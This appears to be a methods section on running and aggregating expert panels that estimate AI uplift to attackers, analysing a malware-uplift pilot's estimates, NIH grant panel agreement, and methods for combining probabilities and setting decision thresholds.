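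A better rule is to stop when the panel has discussed every fact on the agenda and nobody offers a new one when asked. Hurrying the panel makes new facts less likely to come up. *Shared Information Bias*, a textbook chapter, explains that groups rely more on shared information when they want closure, as they do under a time limit, and that the bias is strongest on matters of judgment where the group seeks consensus. Longer meetings give unshared facts more chance to come up, but experts won't stay all day, so cutting the number of questions makes more sense. The ransomware experts each made 50 estimates, and a three-hour workshop would allow less than four minutes for each. The organiser can keep only the questions where members' first-round reasons suggest that they know different things.

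After the meeting, members revise their estimates in private. If they only drift towards one another's numbers, the new estimates stay within the range of the first round. In the three-member example, pooling the facts takes everyone from 20 or 33 percent to 89, which is outside that range. A move like this usually means that members learned something, though people who already lean the same way can also talk one another into a more extreme view. The written explanations should show which happened.

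## Testing the record for dependence and combining the estimates

Outsiders can judge how independent a panel's members were only from its record, and few panels on dangerous capabilities have published enough of one. A small pilot on malware is an exception. Its paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), includes the first and final estimates of seven cybersecurity experts and the reasons some of them gave.

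### Five experts, two opinions

The experts estimated how likely a criminal gang would be to create malware and install it on a large company's network after tricking its way in. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25 percent. The experts then estimated the gang's chance with help from a language model, given the hardest puzzle the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. They did this for five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve.

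The workshop ran online for two hours. The organisers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions small. For each puzzle, experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate alone, five minutes to discuss their estimates as a group, and two and a half minutes to revise. Two of the seven experts left partway through, and the table shows the five who stayed.

| Fastest human team | Group A, first → final (%) | Group B, first → final (%) | Gap between final group averages |
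|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30→28, 35→28, 27→28 | 25→25.5, 25.5→25.5 | 2.5 points |
| 42 minutes | 55→45, 35→35, 42→45 | 27→27, 30→28 | 14.2 |
| 2 hours | 40→40, 30→32, 50→45 | 30→30, 30→30 | 9.0 |
| 4 hours | 55→60, 40→55, 60→60 | 35→33, 32→33 | 25.3 |
| 5.5 hours | 65→70, 70→70, 75→75 | 37→38, 38→38 | 33.7 |

On the hardest puzzle, the five final estimates average 58 percent, but none of them is within 11 points of that figure. The median is 70 percent only because Group A had three members and Group B had two. If one of the members at 70 had been in Group B and ended at 38 like the others there, the median would have been 38.

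The five experts are worth about two independent ones. Suppose that members of the same group make the same error and that the two groups' errors are unrelated. The panel's average is then three-fifths of one opinion plus two-fifths of another, and its variance is (9/25 + 4/25)σ², or 13/25 of a single judge's. The effective number of judges is therefore 25/13, or about 1.9. The assumption of identical errors within a group is close to accurate here because the correlation within groups, estimated from these five numbers, is 0.99. However, that correlation measures agreement, not error, and two groups give only a very rough estimate.

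### Whether discussion split the groups

Only the first estimates for the easiest puzzle came before the experts had discussed any of the puzzles. In Group A, these ranged from 27 to 35 percent, including the estimate of one member who later left. In Group B, they were 25, 25.5 and 75 percent. The expert who gave 75, and who also left later, lowered the estimate to 30 after the discussion without recording a reason. From the second puzzle on, the experts made every "first" estimate after at least one discussion with the same people. Among the five who stayed, the gap between the groups' average first estimates grew from 5 percentage points on the easiest puzzle to 33 on the hardest.

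No expert changed their estimate by more than 5 points after discussing the hardest puzzle, but earlier discussions may already have influenced them, and comparing the two rounds for that puzzle alone would not show this. On the four-hour puzzle, one member of Group A rose from 40 to 55 percent after seeing colleagues at 55 and 60, then started the next puzzle at 70, noting that it was similar to the previous one. A member of Group B wrote on the last puzzle, "From discussion, I think I should be anchoring more on" whether the puzzle resembled a real network, and less on how hard it was. The experts were supposed to write their reasons alongside their first estimates, so this remark probably refers to an earlier discussion, though the expert could have added it afterwards.

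Murray and colleagues also report that each group settled on its own argument. Group A reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work is much messier than a self-contained puzzle and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

But the groups may have differed from the start. The organisers put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and gave each group people from the public and private sectors, which is sensible but isn't random assignment. The two lowest estimates for the easiest puzzle came from Group B. That puzzle was also unlikely to reveal a disagreement about the harder ones, because experts on both sides could agree that a model that can solve only seven-minute puzzles adds little. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*,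 experts' estimates of uplift also spread out as the benchmark tasks got harder. And even if five independent people were assigned at random, there would be a one in five chance that everyone in one group gave higher estimates than everyone in the other.

Discussion probably accounts for some of the 34-point gap, since the record contains traces of it from at least two experts, but we can't tell from the record how much. The organisers could have measured its effect by collecting private estimates for all five puzzles before the first discussion. This would have taken no extra time, because the experts already spent those minutes estimating alone.

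Other weaknesses affected both groups, so comparing the groups can't detect them. The 25 percent baseline came from professional forecasters in another study, and an error in it would have carried over into everyone's answers. Several early estimates, such as 25.1 and 25.5 percent, look like the baseline with a little added, so the close agreement on the easiest puzzle largely reflects the number the organisers supplied. The puzzles also came in order of increasing difficulty, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. All five gave their highest estimate on the last puzzle, which could reflect its difficulty, its position or both.

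The organisers excluded two other experts because they had misread the question. That is a good reason to leave answers out of an average, but the published table lists only seven of the nine participants. The excluded numbers therefore seem to be missing, and readers can't check how much the exclusion mattered. It could matter a lot on a panel this small, since two more members in Group B at 38 percent would have moved the median from 70 to 38.

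Any weakness in this panel carries over to studies that use it as a benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz compared their simulated experts with these two human groups. A language model that comes close to one group has matched one of two opinions, and a few short conversations may have helped to form that opinion.

### Four panels and the same grant applications

Grant review offers a better test of whether discussion makes separate panels agree more. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, recruited 42 experienced reviewers from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and formed four panels to judge applications from the same pool of 25. On each panel, every application was first scored privately by three members, from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each, and all its members gave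 final scores.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Agreement | Private scores, all applications | Private scores, discussed applications only | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within panels | 0.090 | −0.224 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | −0.012 | −0.052 |

Discussion brought the members of each panel much closer together but did not bring the panels closer to one another. For the applications that were discussed, agreement between panels was about zero both before and after discussion. The paper emphasises a fall in agreement between panels from 0.231 to −0.052, but this does not show that discussion drove the panels apart, because the first figure includes applications that the panels never discussed.

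Panels could give the same application widely different scores. Three panels discussed an application that the paper calls "Abel". Their reviewers' average private scores were 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3, and the panels' final scores were 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0. The fourth panel ranked the application too low to discuss.

Some scores changed because reviewers discussed the scale itself. On another application, all three reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that 4 was "a very high score" given the concerns they had raised, and all three changed to 5. Reviewers on another panel gave the same application a 3. Panels in which members challenged each other's scores more often also changed more scores, though four panels are too few to establish a cause.

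These were simulated panels with no money at stake. Every application had also won funding, either at once or after resubmission, so the applications may have been too similar in quality for reviewers to rank consistently. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of European Union research grants, found very high agreement before and after reviewers met. But only one group, usually of three reviewers, discussed each proposal, so the analysis can't show whether a second group would have reached the same score.

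A panel that has to rate uplift as "moderate" or "substantial" is using a scale as vague as the grant reviewers', so it could well develop its own meanings for those words too.

### Checks an organiser can build in

Parallel panels, such as the two separate groups of five suggested earlier, are the most direct check for dependence that arises during discussion. Suppose the organiser assigns members at random and their first-round estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the members' judgments stay independent, each group's average will have a standard deviation of 15/√5, or 6.7 points, and the difference between the two averages will have a standard deviation of 6.7 × √2, or 9.5 points. A gap of more than 19 points should then occur only about one time in twenty. If the final averages are 34 points apart, the estimates within each group have probably shifted together. A small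 gap is less informative, because both groups may share the same mistake.

The Great Barrier Reef trial by Hemming and colleagues is a good model. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes how the organisers assigned participants to groups at random and showed them only their own group's estimates and comments. Their charts plot both rounds of estimates beside the value researchers later measured, and mark the people who dropped out. The comments explain some large changes between rounds. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, realised during the discussion that this was a mistake, and changed it to 0.6, much closer to the measured value of 0.14.

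Splitting a panel gives each group fewer people's knowledge to draw on and the moderator twice as many meetings to run. An organiser who can't split the panel can still randomise the order of the questions, separately for each member, during the private round, and then compare the estimates of members who met a question early with those of members who met it late. With ten people, the comparison will reveal only a large order effect, but randomising is still worthwhile because it keeps the order from pushing everyone's estimates in the same direction.

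Errors that all members share show up only on questions with known answers. Agreement is a poor substitute for such questions. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed panels whose answers researchers could check and concluded that "expert agreement does not predict expert panel performance". With a set of practice questions, an organiser can estimate

effective number of judges = members' average squared error / average squared error of the panel's mean.

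For example, suppose that over twenty questions the ten members' squared errors average 400, while those of the panel's mean average 150, so the effective number is 400/150, or 2.7. The variance of the members' estimates on each question averages 250, the difference between the two figures. Someone who assumed the ten judges were independent would infer from that variance that the panel's mean is typically off by about 5 points, when it is off by about 12. This version of the effective number also counts a constant bias as dependence, which is useful because averaging doesn't remove a constant bias either. However, it is weak evidence about a weapons question if the practice questions cover something the members know much better.

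Movement between rounds is the easiest to check, since it requires only the two sets of estimates and the reasons for each change. The reasons show whether members learned something or only drifted together. As the malware pilot shows, a reader should also compare each first estimate with the same person's final answer to the previous question. If the record contains only a final consensus, neither check is possible, and it is safest to treat the consensus as little more than one opinion.

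### One set of numbers, several answers

Wilson (2017) points out in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* that most mathematical methods for combining judgments assume independent experts. The final estimates for the hardest puzzle, which were 70, 70, 75, 38 and 38 percent, show how much the choice of method matters.

| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
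| Mean | 58% |
| Median | 70% |
| Mean of the two groups' averages | 55% |
| Average of log-odds | 59% |
| Average of log-odds, doubled | 67% |
| Mean pushed towards 0 or 100 with a beta curve | 73% |
| Past performance, if Group B has the better record | 52% |
| Past performance, if Group A has the better record | 65% |
| Correction for shared information | 64% |
| Stronger correction for shared information | 71% |

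(The pilot didn't collect what the last four rows need. They assume that the better group's members get weights of 0.3 each, or 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 in Group A, with the remaining weight divided among the others, and that members expected their colleagues to average 52 percent.)

If the threshold were 60 percent, the choice of method would determine the verdict. The organiser should therefore choose and record a method before seeing any estimates.

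The median limits the effect of one extreme estimate, but on a divided panel it falls among the larger group's estimates, and it can discard information. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) compared 21 ways of combining forecasts of world events and of whether published findings would replicate. The median was among the weakest on at least one measure in every data set. They suggest that people who keep an unusual estimate after a discussion may have good reasons for it.

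To average log-odds, the organiser converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), averages the results, and converts back. The answer is close to the ordinary mean when the probabilities are near the middle of the scale, but it differs greatly for rare events. For the five experts imagined earlier, who put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.005, 0.05, 0.3, 1 and 10 percent, the ordinary mean is 2.3 percent and the log-odds average is 0.24 percent. If the lowest expert divided her estimate by 100, the log-odds average would fall to 0.10 percent while the mean would hardly change. An expert who answers close to zero therefore has great influence on the log-odds average, while one who answers high has great influence on the mean. If each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, the ordinary mean is the correct chance of a catastrophe, so it is the better choice when a panel's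 job is to guard against one.

### When to push an average towards certainty

Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious when members have different evidence. Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and three people each have independent evidence that would, on its own, make "yes" 70 percent likely. Together, their evidence makes "yes" 93 percent likely, but the average of their estimates is still 70 percent. Researchers try to correct for this by pushing the average away from 50 percent, which they call extremising.

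How far the organiser should extremise the average estimate depends on how many independent sources of evidence the panel has. Starting from even odds, the organiser would multiply the average log-odds by that number. Treating the malware experts as two sources gives 67 percent, and treating them as five gives 86 percent. Extremising the average from a panel whose members copied one another therefore counts the same evidence several times.

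In the comparison by Hanea and colleagues, an extremised mean performed best overall and the plain mean was often among the worst, though most methods scored very similarly. But they used the known answers to tune how far to push the mean away from 50 percent, and the plain averages were already on the right side of 50 percent more than 84 percent of the time. A panel judging an unprecedented risk has no known answers to tune with and can't assume its average is on the right side. If the average is on the wrong side, extremising makes the error worse.

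Extremising also doesn't suit questions about rates, such as the malware question. If independent experts all conclude that 38 out of 100 gangs would succeed, their agreement is a reason to be more confident in that figure, not to lower it. The method makes sense only for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Weighting members by past performance

Cooke's method gives more weight to members who score well on practice questions from their own field, chosen because the organiser already knows the answers. Members give a range for each answer, and they score well if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. Hanea and colleagues report that these weights have beaten equal weights in tests on quantities, such as prices or measurements. Scoring probabilities reliably takes many more practice questions, because an event either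 happens or doesn't, and one outcome is little evidence of whether 60 percent was a better answer than 80.

Good test questions about weapons uplift are hard to find, but an organiser might use the results of earlier laboratory trials if the members haven't seen them. Weighting members by their scores doesn't remove dependence, and it can increase it if the best scorers all trained in the same place or sat in the same discussion group. The organiser should therefore check who holds most of the weight before using the combined estimate.

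Hanea and colleagues also tried signs of good judgment that don't require practice questions, such as narrow ranges, quiz scores and a willingness to change one's mind. Some did reasonably well, but it wasn't clear that they justified the extra work for the experts.

### Correcting for what everyone knows

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each member to give an estimate and to predict the average of the other members' estimates. The prediction helps separate what everybody knows from what each person knows privately.

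Suppose every panel member has read a published figure of 25 percent, also has private evidence, and gives the two equal weight. If the true value is 45 percent, the private evidence will average about 45 and the members' estimates about 35. Each member expects her colleagues to know the published figure too. She doesn't know their private evidence, so her best guess is that it points to her own estimate. She therefore predicts that their estimates will average halfway between 25 and her own. Across the panel, these predictions average about 30. The panel's actual average is 5 points higher, a sign that the published figure is pulling the estimates down.

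The basic correction adds the difference once, which gives 40. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes adding it twice, which gives 45. In this example, 45 is exactly right because private evidence has half the weight. The double correction would fall short if private evidence had less weight and overshoot if it had more. Rilling proves that, for a large crowd that fits the model, doubling is the strongest correction that never has a larger expected squared error than the plain average. Doubling beat the plain average in all twelve sets of experiments he examined, which ranged from guessing calories to predicting basketball games.

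Those crowds had between 46 and 165 people. On a panel of eight, one odd guess about the others can shift the correction by several points, and doubling the correction also doubles this noise. Palley and Soll also found that their method worked less well when the true value was close to 0 or 100 percent, where many estimates of catastrophic risk lie. If members put a risk at 1 percent on average and expect others to say 3 percent, the basic correction gives minus 1 percent. If nobody has private evidence against a mistaken belief, everyone expects the others to agree and the method corrects nothing.

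The second number, each member's prediction of their colleagues' estimates, is still worth collecting before any discussion because it takes each member a few seconds. If all members expect their colleagues to give much higher estimates than their own, the panel may believe in a consensus that doesn't exist. The organiser can raise this before members start adjusting their estimates towards it.

For a small panel on AI risk, the most defensible default is a plain mean with no extremising. If members talked in separate groups, the organiser should average within each group and then across groups, which here gives 55 percent. This prevents the larger group from dominating the estimate because of its size, but it gives too much weight to a very small group whose members stayed independent.

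### What the reader should be told

In the malware pilot, the combined figure of 55 percent matches neither group's estimate, and readers also need to know that the experts disagreed about whether success on puzzles carries over to real attacks. An adequate summary could be short: "Three experts who conferred put the chance at 70 to 75 percent, and two who conferred separately put it at 38 percent. They disagreed about whether success on puzzles carries over to real networks. We excluded two others who misread the question." One more sentence could explain where the 25 percent baseline came from.

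The record should list, below the summary, every first and final estimate under a code name, each member's group, the order of the questions, and what members had seen before each answer. It should mark dropouts and exclusions and include the excluded estimates. It should also give the size of any dissent and the reason for it, because "one member disagreed" could mean a difference of 5 points or 50.

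Combining members' ranges can also hide a split. The IDEA protocol recommends averaging everyone's lower bounds and everyone's upper bounds. If the three members of Group A had each given a range of 60 to 80 percent and the two in Group B a range of 30 to 45 percent, the averaged range would be 48 to 66 percent, which contains none of the five best estimates. Assessors can instead turn each member's range into a probability distribution and pool the distributions, which keeps both clusters visible. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes the evidence on which method performs better as mixed, and pooling takes more work, but the averaged range is misleading when a panel is divided.

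### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Missing a dangerous capability could contribute to an attack, while a false alarm delays a product and blocks legitimate users. If the panel puts the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at p, a missed danger costs M, and a false alarm costs F, then treating the model as dangerous has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

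If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 10 percent. The panel estimates that probability, but whoever answers for the consequences should decide how to weigh a missed danger against a false alarm. If members quietly raise their estimates to be safe, the decision-maker cannot tell how likely they think the danger is, and may add a second margin of safety without knowing about the first.

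The cut-off makes the choice of average more important. Suppose eight members put the chance at 5 percent and two put it at 60 percent. The median is 5 percent, which is below the cut-off, and the mean is 16 percent, which is above it. The organiser should find out what the two dissenters know before anyone chooses a formula. If both are relying on the same test, repeating it may be quicker than arguing about the average, and the developer can keep the stronger safeguards in place in the meantime.

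*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that when a panel only votes, lowering the quorum to avoid missing a danger can backfire. If members already lean towards "yes" because they fear a miss, many will vote yes even on a safe model, and the panel needs a higher quorum to compensate. The table compares two kinds of independent voters on a panel of nine.

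| How members vote | Yes votes needed | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautiously: yes on 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones | 5 of 9 | Under 0.1% | 73% |
| The same | 7 of 9 | 1% | 23% |
| Only when convinced: yes on 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones | 5 of 9 | 73% | Under 0.1% |
| The same | 2 of 9 | 7% | 7% |

A simple majority works badly in both cases. For a large panel, the required share of yes votes should lie between the share of members who would vote yes on a safe model and the share who would vote yes on a dangerous one. An organiser rarely knows either figure, but votes on older models with settled verdicts could provide rough estimates.

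These calculations also assume independent votes. If nine members had formed two blocs, as the malware experts did, whether the panel reached a quorum of two or of seven would depend mostly on the size of the blocs. If each member gives a probability, the organiser can see the blocs and take into account how serious a mistake would be only once, after combining the estimates.
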